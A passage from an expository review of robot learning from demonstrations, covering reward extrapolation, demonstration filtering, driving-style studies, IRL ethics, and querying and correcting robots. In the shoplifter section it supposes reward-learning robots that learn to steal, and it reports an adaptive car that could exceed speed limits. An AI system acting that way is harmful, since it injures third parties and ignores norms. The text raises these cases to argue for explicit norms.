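Here c, k, x₀ and y₀ set the curve's height, steepness and position. The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward. Finally, the method trains a new reward function whose total for each run matches the curve, and trains a new policy on that reward.

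An earlier method, D-REX, used only the order of the noise levels. Chen and colleagues proved that with three levels, D-REX always places the middle run's reward halfway between the other two, whether the middle level is 50% noise or 1%. They also found that the rough reward is inaccurate for very bad runs, because adversarial IRL trains it mainly on the current policy, so they added noise during that training too.

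| Simulated robot | Correlation with true reward: SSRR | D-REX | Score relative to demonstrations: SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 263% | 149% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.94 | −0.02 | 292% | 139% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.97 | 0.62 | 341% | 189% |

The scores in the last two columns somewhat overstate how well both methods perform. For each robot, the researchers trained five reward functions and used the one that correlated best with the true reward, which nobody would know outside a simulation.

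On a real robot arm, SSRR learned a topspin table-tennis stroke from five weak demonstrations. Its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrated ones, and it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for adversarial IRL alone. The researchers demonstrated the stroke themselves and knew that slow returns with little spin were mistakes, but a player who likes long, gentle rallies could produce much the same recordings.

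Random noise may also be a poor stand-in for human error. In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out that the effect of noise depends on whether it hits a crucial moment, and that noise may not produce the full range of bad performance. Their follow-up method, S3RR, degrades the runs more systematically, and the rewards it learned were at least as accurate.

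Extrapolation can also exaggerate what a person wants. Suppose Ruth keeps the mug 20 centimetres from the laptop, and noise reduces the average distance to 10. A robot that extrapolates this trend may conclude that 40 centimetres is better still, because SSRR cannot detect that Ruth was already satisfied with 20.

### Weak demonstrators with different styles

SSRR assumes that all its demonstrations follow one strategy. In *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025) tested it on demonstrations that followed two. On the simulated hopper, SSRR's reward had a correlation of 0.93 or 0.92 with the true task reward when it learned from one strategy at a time, but only 0.58 when it learned from the merged data.

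Their own method, REPRESENT, combines SSRR with MSRD's split between task and strategy rewards. It adds noise and fits a separate curve for each strategy. It then trains all the rewards together so that each strategy's total reward matches its curve, while keeping MSRD's penalty and FLAIR's between-class discrimination. The method therefore assumes both that noise makes people worse at achieving what they want and that whatever their strategies have in common is the task. Like MSRD, it needs strategy labels.

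With two simulated strategies, REPRESENT's task reward correlated with the true reward at 0.95 for the hopper and 0.93 for HalfCheetah, compared with 0.58 and 0.82 for SSRR on merged data. Policies trained on REPRESENT's combined rewards beat the demonstrations in every case, by margins ranging from 10% for one hopper strategy to more than a factor of ten for one pendulum strategy. Adding a third strategy to HalfCheetah lowered the first strategy's score from 3,930 to 2,279, though this was still well above the demonstrations.

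The improvement was much smaller with human demonstrations. The experimenters used a keyboard to steer a simulated arm that moved a kettle across a stove, either by pushing its body or by holding its handle. The score was the kettle's distance from its target, added up over time. REPRESENT reduced this total by less than 1% for pushing the body and by 3% for holding the handle. A policy that used only the shared task reward did better, reducing it by 13% compared with the better of the two strategies.

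All these scores measure how well the robot did the task, even when it was using a strategy reward. A policy could score well while ignoring the person's style, and on the kettle task, the policy that ignored style scored best. The results support the claim that REPRESENT can outperform several weak demonstrators, but they are much weaker evidence that it keeps each demonstrator's preferences.

### Could a quality filter throw away a preference?

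A more direct approach is to discard bad demonstrations and learn from the rest. Kuhar and colleagues argue that a robot can't judge quality without outside help, since even one person's demonstrations can differ greatly. Their method, Learning to Discern, starts from demonstrations that somebody has labelled good, okay or bad, and assumes the labels reflect skill.

The method cuts each demonstration into short segments and records how far into the task each one occurs, because the same movement can be good early on and bad later. A network learns to place segments with the same label close together and segments with different labels far apart. It also learns to group the closing moments of all demonstrations, which look alike however good the demonstration is. A second network learns to give higher scores to segments from better demonstrations. The method judges a new demonstration by counting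 how many of its segments look good.

Kuhar and colleagues tested the filter on demonstrations from six operators, who each put a square nut on a peg 50 times. They trained it on three operators' demonstrations, then used it to pick the best 50 of the other three's 150. Exactly 50 of those 150 were labeled "good". They also tested the filter by Gandhi and colleagues, which accepts demonstrations that resemble an expert's.

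| Filter | Good demonstrations picked (of 50) | Success of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18 | 20% |
| Resemblance to an expert | 23 | 38% |
| Learning to Discern | 39 | 44% |
| Perfect choice | 50 | 46% |

With a real arm that stacked blocks, the filter raised success from 50% to 80%, though over only ten trials.

The nut experiment comes close to testing whether a filter discards good work in an unfamiliar style. Filtering by resemblance to an expert missed 27 of the 50 good demonstrations, and Learning to Discern missed 11. That is a clear improvement, but it rests on very few people. There were three operators on each side and 50 demonstrations for each label, which implies one operator per label. The filter therefore had only one person as its model of "good" and could not tell that person's skill from their habits. Kuhar and colleagues say that the line between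 high and low quality is often blurred and depends partly on the demonstrator's style.

In the nut task everybody wanted the nut on the peg, so the experiment can't show what happens when people want different things. The coffee run can. Take 100 trips, 75 from people like Ruth and 25 from people like Omar, and suppose that whoever labels them marks every laptop crossing as bad:

| | Long route (kept) | Short route (discarded) |
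|---|---|---|
| People like Ruth | 66 | 9 |
| People like Omar | 3 | 22 |

Omar's group supplied a quarter of the original trips but only 4% of the filtered ones. In the three that remain, they avoided the laptop by mistake, so the filter has removed every trip that showed their actual preference. Before filtering, the robot would have inferred a laptop penalty of 3.8 points. Every trip left after filtering avoids the laptop, so the best-fitting penalty has no upper limit.

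Even a perfectly accurate filter would do this, because the fault is in the labels. If the person labelling the trips marked only spills as bad, the filter would keep most of Omar's crossings. It would also keep a preference the labeller finds silly, as long as the labels record whether the coffee spilled, not which route it took. Omar's own labels would be better still, since he knows which of his trips went wrong. MIND MELD would have the same problem if its calibration task treated the long route as the right answer, because the robot would learn to "correct" Omar's steering.

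A robot can sometimes tell a preference from a mistake by making the task easier. Suppose Pete and Omar use the same awkward joystick, and each has a beta of 0.5. Pete takes the long route 73% of the time and Omar 27%. With a better joystick that raises beta to 1, Pete takes it 88% of the time and Omar 12%, so each takes the route he prefers more often. If Tess also gets the better joystick, she will stay near 70% if she was already steering reliably, but will take the long route nearly every time if she was struggling with the controls.

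Gombolay describes a related approach for cases where people perform badly because a problem is too large or their workload is too heavy. The robot learns how they handle smaller versions of the problem and applies the same model to the large one. This assumes that people want the same things in both, just as the joystick test assumes that better controls change only how well people steer. If the old joystick was tiring to hold, Omar may have been cutting across the laptop partly to rest his thumb. With the new one he might start going the long way round, and the robot would wrongly conclude that his earlier crossings were steering mistakes.

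## Do demonstrations show what people want, and what a robot ought to do?

Suppose a robot can distinguish Omar's preferences from his steering mistakes and has inferred exactly which reward explains his behaviour. When Omar carries a mug himself, he nearly always takes the short route over the laptop, because he can feel when the coffee starts to tip. He can't feel that when the robot is carrying the mug, so he wants the robot to go around the laptop. If the robot acts on the reward it inferred, it will take the short route instead.

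A demonstration may not show what a person wants a robot to do, and even when it does, copying it may be wrong. For example, an owner who enjoys soaking her flatmate's laptop may want the robot to copy her, but the robot still shouldn't do it.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Most of the evidence on whether people want a machine to imitate them comes from driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this with 15 students in a simulator. Each student drove a 9.6-mile course and, at a later session, rode as a passenger through four traffic situations, each in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's. The researchers didn't tell the students that one of the styles was theirs. They also changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings, because people in a pilot study had recognised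 their own driving from quirks such as braking too early.

The researchers scored how defensive each drive was, using measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at junctions. Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). But the difference was significant in only two of the four situations, and in one of the others the average preference was more aggressive than the students' own driving. Six of the 15 students never preferred another style to their own. The evidence is probably also weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test treats about 60 ratings as independent although each student gave several.

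Depending on the situation, 80% to 93% of the students preferred the driving style they had rated as most like their own, but 46% to 67% had identified the wrong style as theirs. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, but the defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving. After a replay of their own driving, one student complained that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have". Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. However, the students rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so some may have decided that a ride resembled their own driving because they liked it.

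A larger study of steering also found that people preferred a calmer style. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a simulator with a moving platform and a winding country road with oncoming trucks. The computer controlled the speed throughout, so the styles differed mainly in steering. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 gave these average ratings:

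| Steering style | Comfort (of 10) | Satisfaction (of 10) | Trust (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive (gentle, moves away from trucks) | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Exact centre of the lane | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 |
| Replay of the person's own steering | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sporty (cuts curves) | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 |

The passive style did significantly better than the replay on all three measures. Comfort ratings for the replay varied much more between people, and the researchers say that only some people preferred their own style. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as their own.

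The replay was at a disadvantage because it reproduced people's steering errors as well as their style, and half of the participants had never driven a simulator before. Participants may have given it low ratings partly because they disliked the unsteady driving, rather than because they wanted a different style.

Asking people how they drive is a poor substitute for recording them. In *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (Haselberger, Schick and Müller, 2024), 62 people filled in a questionnaire about their driving style and drove a research car on public roads. Their answers correlated modestly with how hard and how abruptly they accelerated, but were little help in predicting how they took curves. The study didn't test how participants wanted an automated car to drive.

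Other studies come closer to supporting imitation. Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and Romano (2022), in *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, found that 24 people gave a replay of their own driving more positive feedback than three other automated styles, though the difference was significant only against the fastest. In *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023), 103 people read descriptions of roads, weather and traffic, then stated how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to go. On average they wanted the car to go slightly slower, but those with the most trust in automated cars wanted nearly the same speed. The journeys were imagined, but if trust does explain the difference, a car that learned to be cautious for a nervous new owner might be too slow for her once she trusted it more.

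In the newest study, *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove a simulated motorway and then tuned an automated car on a touchscreen, instead of choosing from a few ready-made styles. The automated drives were slower and smoother than their own, with larger gaps to the car ahead. The automated car also kept closer to the middle of the lane, but that may reflect the controller's precision more than anyone's choice.

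These studies suggest that many people want an automated car to drive somewhat more cautiously than they do. But a substantial minority prefer their own style or a bolder one, so the studies don't support making every car more cautious than its owner.

### Learning a style and then adjusting it

*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) starts from a person's own driving and summarises its style in three numbers. Neural networks use these numbers and the current traffic to predict the person's speed, following distance and moments for changing lanes. Conventional controllers then carry out the manoeuvres within safety limits.

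The researchers trained the networks on data from 30 people, who also filled in a questionnaire about aggressive driving. One part of the system learned to predict a person's questionnaire score from the three numbers. The researchers can use these predictions to work out how to change the numbers to make the driving more or less aggressive while keeping other habits, such as time spent in the left lane, roughly the same.

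In a test with 24 other people, the system reproduced their average speed with 94% accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81%. Each person also rode in two other versions, one shifted 15 points up the questionnaire's 11-to-55 scale and one shifted 15 points down. More than 20% preferred the more aggressive version and more than 25% the more cautious one. Conscientious people tended to favour caution, while self-described fast drivers tended to favour aggression. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and some of the correlations may be due to chance because there were so many traits and ratings to compare.

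MAVERIC can shift a driving style in either direction, but it can't yet determine how far to shift it for a particular person. Recordings of manual driving can't provide this information, however many there are. Suppose a driver minds a short gap to the car ahead more as a passenger than when she is driving. She is driving in every recording, so her feelings as a passenger never affect her choices. The kitchen temperature that nobody could adjust presented the same problem. The robot needs evidence from situations in which the machine is in control.

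*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) collects this kind of evidence. Its system controls a car's speed, and drivers can override it with the pedals. People react late, so the system assumes the driver wanted the change to begin earlier, by half the length of the intervention but at most three seconds. People also overreact, so the system averages the driver's speed with the speed it had planned. If it planned 60 km/h and the driver sped up to 70, it plans 65 on the next trip. If the driver speeds up to 70 again, it plans 67.5.

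In a simulator study of 43 people, average satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.3 out of 5, and the share of time drivers spent overriding the system fell from 55% to 23%. Everyone tried the ordinary system first, so growing familiarity may explain part of the improvement. The study also didn't test a car that copied manual driving, so it can't show that learning from interventions works better than imitation.

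Recent systems also let people state what they want. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) still assume that users expect a car to drive much as they themselves do, but let users set the driving style with a single number. *Drive My Way* (2026) combines a person's long-term preferences with instructions to drive more conservatively or aggressively on a particular trip.

Better knowledge of what a driver wants can make the ethical problem worse. In the study by Schwager and colleagues, the ordinary system never exceeded the speed limit, but the adaptive one could if the driver had previously pushed it over the limit in the same place.

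### Learning from shoplifters

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that IRL is not enough to make a machine act ethically. They were responding to a suggestion by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark that machines could learn human values by observing behaviour. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People judge an action by the agent's intentions and reasons, by the norms that apply, and by what the agent would have done in other circumstances.
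2. Observed behaviour doesn't settle these matters.
3. A robot that acts among people has to be able to account for its actions in these terms, and to correct itself when it gets them wrong.
4. IRL provides only a reward function fitted to behaviour.
5. Therefore, a robot needs something besides IRL.

They use the example of a person opening a fire hydrant. Her intention may be to put out a fire, and her reason may be that people are inside the house. A norm against using water during a drought may count against her action. To judge her, we might also want to know whether she would have opened the hydrant without a fire. Different actions can also follow the same norm. For example, calling a nurse and holding a patient's hand are both ways to help somebody in pain.

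The argument is weakest on intentions, because IRL is designed to infer what somebody is trying to achieve. The paper also claims that an IRL system contains no values that anyone could look up and change. That claim is too strong for the coffee robot, whose penalty for crossing a laptop is a single number, though it is more accurate for a large neural network. The argument is stronger on reasons and norms, as a shop example shows.

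A shopper sees a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to her. If she buys it, she gains 30. If she steals it, she gains 60, but loses 100 if somebody catches her. (There is also a tiny cost for time spent in the shop, which we can ignore.) With q for the chance of getting caught, stealing is better when

60 − 100q > 30

or when q is below 0.3. A reinforcement learner in that shop will learn to steal, and an IRL system that learns from its behaviour will learn the same. Arnold and colleagues argue this without running an experiment, and they acknowledge that other ways of learning morality by observation have the same problem.

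Learning only from people who don't steal may not be enough either. Suppose one shopper feels so bad about stealing that it would be like losing 50 dollars, and another is only afraid of getting caught:

| | Buys | Steals, caught half the time | Steals, never caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest shopper | 30 | −40 | 10 |
| Frightened shopper | 30 | 10 | 60 |

In a shop with cameras, where thieves get caught half the time, an honest shopper and one who is only afraid of getting caught both buy a trinket. In a shop without cameras, only the honest one does. A robot that had watched the frightened shopper in the first shop might steal in the second, although it had never seen a theft.

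The robot could find out what each shopper would do without cameras by observing them in both shops, just as it learned more about Ruth from tables of different sizes. IRL can therefore answer some of the counterfactual questions in the argument if the demonstrations are varied enough. But if the demonstrators do steal, further observation will only make the robot more certain that they want to.

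### Rules that a reward can't outweigh

Even the honest shopper's reward describes honesty poorly. It treats theft as a cost of 50 dollars, so in a shop without cameras, a robot maximising that reward would steal anything priced above 50 dollars. Most people who think stealing is wrong think so however expensive the goods are.

Arnold and colleagues propose storing norms separately, as explicit rules that an action or situation is obligatory, permitted or forbidden under certain conditions. The robot first narrows its options to those that best satisfy the norms, then picks the one with the highest reward. In their illustration, a robot on a small grid can reach either of two goals. The nearer goal offers more reward, but a norm forbids it, so the robot goes to the other one. In the shop, a rule against leaving with unpaid goods would exclude theft, whatever the goods cost. Such a rule also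 covers situations that nobody has demonstrated, which matters because a robot shouldn't have to see or attempt a stabbing to learn that it mustn't stab people.

Rules can also refer to the past, which an ordinary reward function can't. Suppose Ruth and Omar take turns getting the first coffee, but nothing in the robot's current state records who was first yesterday. Whether the robot always serves Ruth first or tosses a coin, it will be wrong half the time on average. Adding "who was first yesterday" to the state solves the problem. The paper argues that something other than IRL then has to decide which parts of the past matter. This is true, but every method described so far already requires engineers to decide what to record, such as whether Helen's mug has a lid.

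The paper suggests that a robot could get its norms by translating spoken instructions, or by learning from examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In both cases, someone has to judge what is acceptable. Norms can also conflict, as they do for the person at the hydrant during a drought, so the robot needs some way to rank them.

One reply from defenders of reward learning is that a robot can infer a reward without adopting it. A robot that learns what a shoplifter wants needn't want to steal, just as the robot described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needn't want coffee itself. But their robot still maximises the human's reward, so it would help a shoplifter steal. The reply works only if something besides the human's reward limits what the robot will do for them.

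Another reply is that robots can learn such limits from demonstrations, as in the method by Shah, Lisowska and colleagues that infers which states are forbidden. But that method can infer a ban only on states that nobody has visited, so one shoplifter among a thousand customers would stop it from inferring a ban on theft.

A third reply is that robots can learn from other evidence besides demonstrations, such as instructions, corrections, comparisons and explicit judgements about a named value like fairness. This answers much of the objection, since Arnold and colleagues criticise IRL by itself and propose a combination of their own. But the other evidence also comes from people, who can be mistaken about what a robot ought to do.

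### What can a demonstration reveal?

Philosophers who write about alignment distinguish several things that a machine could follow. Take a commuter who drives very close to the car ahead because she has to be at work by nine:

| What the machine could follow | In the commuter's case | What her driving reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Her intention | To be at work by nine | Often a good deal, though other goals may fit the same trip |
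| Her revealed preference | A shorter gap in return for less delay | This trade-off, if the robot has the right model of how she chooses |
| Her informed preference | The gap she would choose if she knew how little time she was saving | Little, unless the robot knows what she is mistaken about |
| Her interests | To arrive unhurt | Little; accident statistics are better evidence |
| Moral values | Not to endanger other people | At most how far she acts on them |

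Demonstrations are therefore best at revealing intentions and preferences. Even then the robot has to be careful, because the driving studies show that a preference revealed at the wheel may not apply in the passenger seat. Riding as a passenger may also bring people closer to an informed preference. The student who complained about too much room had learned something about that way of driving that wasn't obvious at the wheel.

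Preferences are an unreliable guide to interests, partly because people adapt to what they can get. A care home resident who has rarely had help may have stopped asking for a second cup of tea. A robot that learns from her behaviour will infer that she wants only one, and predicting her behaviour more accurately will make it less likely to bring her another.

Moral values raise a different difficulty, because what people do doesn't by itself establish what they ought to do. By the theorem about planners and rewards, behaviour alone doesn't even establish what people want. Better psychology could help a robot understand the commuter's preferences and interests, but the robot would still need a moral judgement about how much risk she may impose on others.

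### When users disagree about what is right

A car can give one passenger a brisk ride and another a gentle one, but adapting to each passenger doesn't work when they disagree about how to treat other people. One passenger's preference for a brisk ride also affects a cyclist on the same road, who never gave the car a demonstration.

Pooling makes moral disagreement look like a moderate moral view. Suppose nine shoppers in ten always buy the trinket and one always steals it, in a shop where nobody gets caught. A robot fits one noisily rational shopper to all of them, with beta at 0.2 per dollar and m for the cost she attaches to stealing. Buying is worth 30 and stealing 60 − m, so

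0.2 × (m − 30) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2

and m is 41. The resulting robot is honest about cheap goods and steals anything that costs more than 41 dollars, which is nobody's idea of honesty. If nine in ten steal, m falls to 19 and the robot steals the trinket too. Theft didn't become more acceptable when more people did it, but the robot has nothing else to go by.

Learning a separate reward for each group would keep the two views apart, but the robot would still have to decide which one to act on. Political philosophers have proposed several fair ways to choose principles for people who disagree. One is to look for rules that people with different outlooks can each accept for their own reasons. Another, from John Rawls, is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. A third is to discuss the options and vote. All of these depend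 on what people can accept or justify to one another, and recordings of their behaviour contain very little information about that.

Ruth and Omar might agree that the robot mustn't carry coffee over anyone's laptop without the owner's permission. Omar could accept this rule even though he takes the short route himself, because he wouldn't want a stranger to decide what happens to his things. The robot could still learn from his demonstrations how to carry coffee past his own laptop, but they would no longer count as permission to carry it over Ruth's.

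## Can people check and correct what the robot has learned?

After its first few demonstrations, a robot can ask about whatever they left unclear. Its users can also correct it while it works, or test it before they trust it with a task like handling hot coffee. These exchanges can resolve some of the ambiguity in demonstrations, but they depend on people understanding what the robot needs from them, and people also differ in how well they understand this.

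### Asking about the weak points

Suppose Ruth keeps the mug upright on every trip but passes the laptop at very different distances. She may not care about the distance, or she may have been too busy keeping the mug level to control it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, present a method that looks for such gaps and asks about them. Instead of one rationality parameter for the whole person, they use one for each feature:

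P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ is the trajectory's total for a feature, w is how much the person cares about it, and β is how reliably her demonstrations reflect that. Each β appears only in a product with its w. If the product is near zero, the robot can't tell whether Ruth was indifferent or inattentive, so it does the following:

1. A language model goes through the available features and keeps those that a typical person would consider necessary for the task.
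2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators, some of whom pursue the feature while others ignore it, and works out which set of features the person most probably neglected.
4. It names those features, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for a few more demonstrations that focus on them.
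5. It fits a single reward to all the demonstrations. The neglected features get a low β in the first set and a high β in the second, and the other features get the reverse.

In the third step, suppose the spread in Ruth's laptop distances is six times as likely if she neglected the laptop, and the spread in the mug's tilt is 20 times as likely if she attended to the tilt. She may have neglected neither feature, only the laptop, only the tilt, or both. If these four cases start out equally probable, the chance that she neglected only the laptop is 6 / (1 + 6 + 0.05 + 0.3), or 82%.

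Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm carrying coffee. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more. Asking about the features the method picked generally recovered more reward than asking about random ones, and nearly as much as when the robot knew in advance which features the person had neglected.

In a later study with a real robot arm, 12 people each guided a mug across a table under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed how it would do the task. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about.

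| What people got before demonstrating | Change in learned reward | Participants who liked it best |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 2 |
| The robot's own attempt | −0.016 | 5 |
| The name of the uncertain feature | +0.021 | 5 |

Only the named feature led to a better reward, though the gain was small on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not significantly change people's workload. People who had watched the robot's attempt often misjudged which feature the robot had got wrong.

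Most of the gain came from the weighting in the last step. When the researchers gave all the demonstrations equal weight, the result with a named feature was −0.017, no better than without guidance. People who concentrated on one feature had become less careful about the others, and an unweighted method treats that carelessness as a sign that the other features don't matter to them. The question therefore helped mainly by giving the robot information about what people were paying attention to.

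People also understood the question in opposite ways. When told that the robot was uncertain about the laptop, some showed it a safe working distance and moved closer than they otherwise would have, while others stayed as far away as they could. Participants differed from one another about twice as much as they did without guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

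The study doesn't show whether a robot's question can distinguish someone who doesn't care about a feature from someone who wasn't paying attention to it, because the researchers told everyone beforehand to care about all four features. They also chose the feature the robot named, so it was always the right one. In a home, the robot would rely on the language model in the first step to predict what a typical person cares about, and that prediction could be wrong for Omar, who isn't typical.

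Sometimes people can't answer a question about what they prefer without trying the options, as when someone wearing a powered exoskeleton has to walk in a new setting to know whether she likes it. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) presents an algorithm for choosing which settings to try. The user compares each new setting with the previous one. One model learns how the settings affect her, for instance how much energy she uses, while a second learns how she values those effects. The algorithm then picks the trial that should most reduce the uncertainty about which settings she would prefer to the current one.

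The study tested the method only in simulation, on 30 users whose bodies and preferences all differed. The method needed fewer comparisons than one that chose trials only to learn about the reward. But the simulation assumes that people need about 200 comparisons to get used to the device, or nearly seven hours at two minutes each.

### What stopping a robot reveals

If Ruth grabs the arm as it heads for the laptop and pushes it round the other way, the robot learns that she prefers the new path to the rest of its planned path. It shouldn't conclude that the new path is ideal, because that path starts from a place where she never wanted the mug to be. The robot can also learn from when she intervened, since she had tolerated everything up to then, or at least hadn't reacted to it.

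Two analyses from 2026 examine how much the timing adds. Both use recordings of 120 people who each supervised a robot arm 64 times as it put shapes into holes of a matching colour. The robot sometimes aimed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and people could take hold of it whenever they liked. The researchers told them the robot was learning from their corrections, but it followed prepared paths.

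In the first analysis, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used 3,585 corrections to infer which position a person had in mind. One network learned how likely people are to intervene at each moment, given the robot's movement and the true goal. A second model used the place where the person took hold of the arm and the direction of the first push. They combined the two as

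P(goal) ∝ P(timing given goal)^0.8 × P(first push given goal)^0.2

For corrections that began in the first 90% of the planned movement, combining the person's first push with its timing located the goal better than either alone. When later corrections were included, the first push alone did better than the combination, because people who corrected that late usually took hold of the arm close to the goal. Timing also added nothing once the robot knew where the person had let go. It is therefore most useful for guessing what someone wants before the correction is over.

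When people intervene depends on more than how bad the robot's behaviour is. Wang and colleagues predicted interventions better from seven features of the movement, such as its smoothness and direction, than from its efficiency alone. In earlier work with the same participants, they found that people step in sooner, sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seems more competent. Reaction time also matters, so if Pete always grabs the arm half a second late, he will look more tolerant than Ruth.

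The second study, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), used 876 corrections that began in the first 90% of the movement. The method turns each correction into comparisons and trains a network to give the better side of each comparison a higher value. For the part of the movement after the intervention, the corrected path counts as better than the planned one, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points. For the part before it, one hypothesis is that each moment was worse than the last, and the other is that the movement improved up to some point and then got worse.

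The network then had to infer the person's goal and predict how many seconds remained before the intervention. In the table, the goal error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the inferred probabilities match the target exactly.

| Comparisons used for training | Goal error | Timing error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path better as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path better at each point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
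| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Rise, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The way people corrected the robot revealed the most about their goal, and what happened just before a correction best predicted when they would step in. A model that combined the point-by-point comparisons with the steady decline did well on both tasks, but it wasn't significantly better than the best single source on either. It also worked about as well for people whose corrections it hadn't been trained on.

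That last result is encouraging for robots that have to serve strangers, but everyone in this experiment wanted the same thing, a shape in the matching hole. The model learned how different people express a shared goal. The data include no disagreement like that between Ruth and Omar, who would stop the same coffee run for opposite reasons. Wang and Fitzgerald also tested predictions only on movements that somebody corrected, so the timing errors don't include false alarms. No robot has yet used the learned values to choose its own movements.

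### A driving test for values

Ruth may prefer to find out what the robot has learned before it spills anything. *Value Alignment Verification* describes a short test for this and compares it to a driving test. The test checks only whether the robot would choose as the person would, which takes fewer questions than finding the robot's exact reward function.

The test works for rewards that are weighted sums of features. For each choice, take the feature totals of the person's best option and subtract those of a worse one. The robot agrees with her if

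w′ · (μ_best − μ_worse) > 0

where w′ stands for the robot's weights and μ for the totals. Suppose the robot subtracts s points for each step and c points for crossing the laptop, while Ruth subtracts 1 and 5. Three tables give three questions:

- If the long route takes three extra steps, Ruth goes round, and the robot agrees if c − 3s > 0.
- If it takes four extra steps, she still goes round, and the robot agrees if c − 4s > 0.
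- If it takes six extra steps, she cuts across, and the robot agrees if 6s − c > 0.

The second and third conditions can both hold only if s is positive, and then the first also holds, so the test can drop the first question. A robot passes if its penalty for a crossing is equivalent to between four and six extra steps. The robot that learned from Ruth's and Omar's pooled recordings fails because its penalty is 3.8. A robot with a penalty of 4.5 passes because on these tables it would always do what Ruth wants.

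The researchers prove that such a test can establish exact alignment if the tester can read the robot's weights, sample its rewards or its estimates of future reward, or have it compare trajectories. Watching the robot's behavior can't establish this with certainty, because a robot that assigns both routes equal value may take the right one during the test and the other the next day.

In a driving simulator, a program asked a simulated person up to 100 questions and turned the answers into tests of whether a reward function was aligned. One test classified every reward function correctly with six questions. In a pilot study with human answers, the best accuracy was 72%. That figure is only a rough indication, because the researchers answered the questions themselves and decided whether a reward was really aligned by judging whether one path it produced seemed reasonable.

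The proof also requires the robot to act rationally on its reward and to use the same features as the person. If the robot has no feature for the lid on Helen's mug, the test can't include the question about the lid that matters most to her. A robot trained by behaviour cloning may have no reward function to report, and if a separate network answers questions about trajectories, its answers might not match how the arm moves.

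Even a perfect test compares the robot with only one person, so a robot that passes Ruth's test will fail Omar's unless it can recognise which of them it is serving. People's answers may also go out of date. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, argues that the preferences people state for an imagined situation may differ from those they have during the task, and that working with a robot can change their preferences.

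### Do people know how to teach a robot?

A person who finds a mistake still has to give the robot a demonstration that fixes it. *Negative Result for Learning from Demonstration* (Gopalan, Moorman and colleagues, 2022) studied how well people do this when a task has several parts. Participants taught a robot arm to mix sand, lime and manure for potted plants. If they taught scooping and pouring as separate steps, the robot could reuse them for any mixture, even after somebody moved the pots. In a trial with ten tasks, the robot completed all ten when taught this way, but only three when taught each mixture as one long movement.

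At first, only 10 of the 28 participants divided the task up. After reading instructions, 24 did, but only seven did so in the way the robot needed. A second experiment with 24 new people compared other kinds of help. A video of an expert teaching a similar task was enough for 25% of those who saw it. Seeing the robot try to use their own lessons after the pots had moved was enough for 58%. A video of an expert teaching part of the very same task worked for everyone, but they all saw it last, after they had already practised, and nobody can record such a video for every chore in every home.

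Gombolay cites this study for the claim that people can become worse teachers if they only watch a robot's attempts without seeing how it makes decisions. But in the comparison of teaching methods, people who watched the robot's attempt taught significantly better than they had with no help. They had also received written instructions with diagrams, which may explain the improvement. In the study by Merker and colleagues, watching the robot made almost no difference. These results suggest that watching a robot fail is a weak form of guidance, but not that it makes people worse teachers.

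In the first experiment by Gopalan and colleagues, participants' teaching scores depended on how they did in an online IQ test, and most of them were university students. A robot that leaves its owner to work out how to divide up a task will probably serve some owners much better than others. Practice may narrow the gap. In a follow-up by Moorman, Singh and colleagues, a series of training tasks enabled people to divide up their demonstrations successfully.

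Explanations don't help everyone equally either. One option is to turn what the robot has learned into a decision tree, which a user can read and edit. Ruth could look for the rule about laptops and change the distance in it, though a short tree can't describe complicated behaviour exactly. Gombolay reports that decision trees and other explanations can help or hinder people depending on their background, and that people sometimes prefer a kind of explanation that doesn't serve them well. Some of this evidence comes from software that advises on neurology, so the pattern may differ for household robots.

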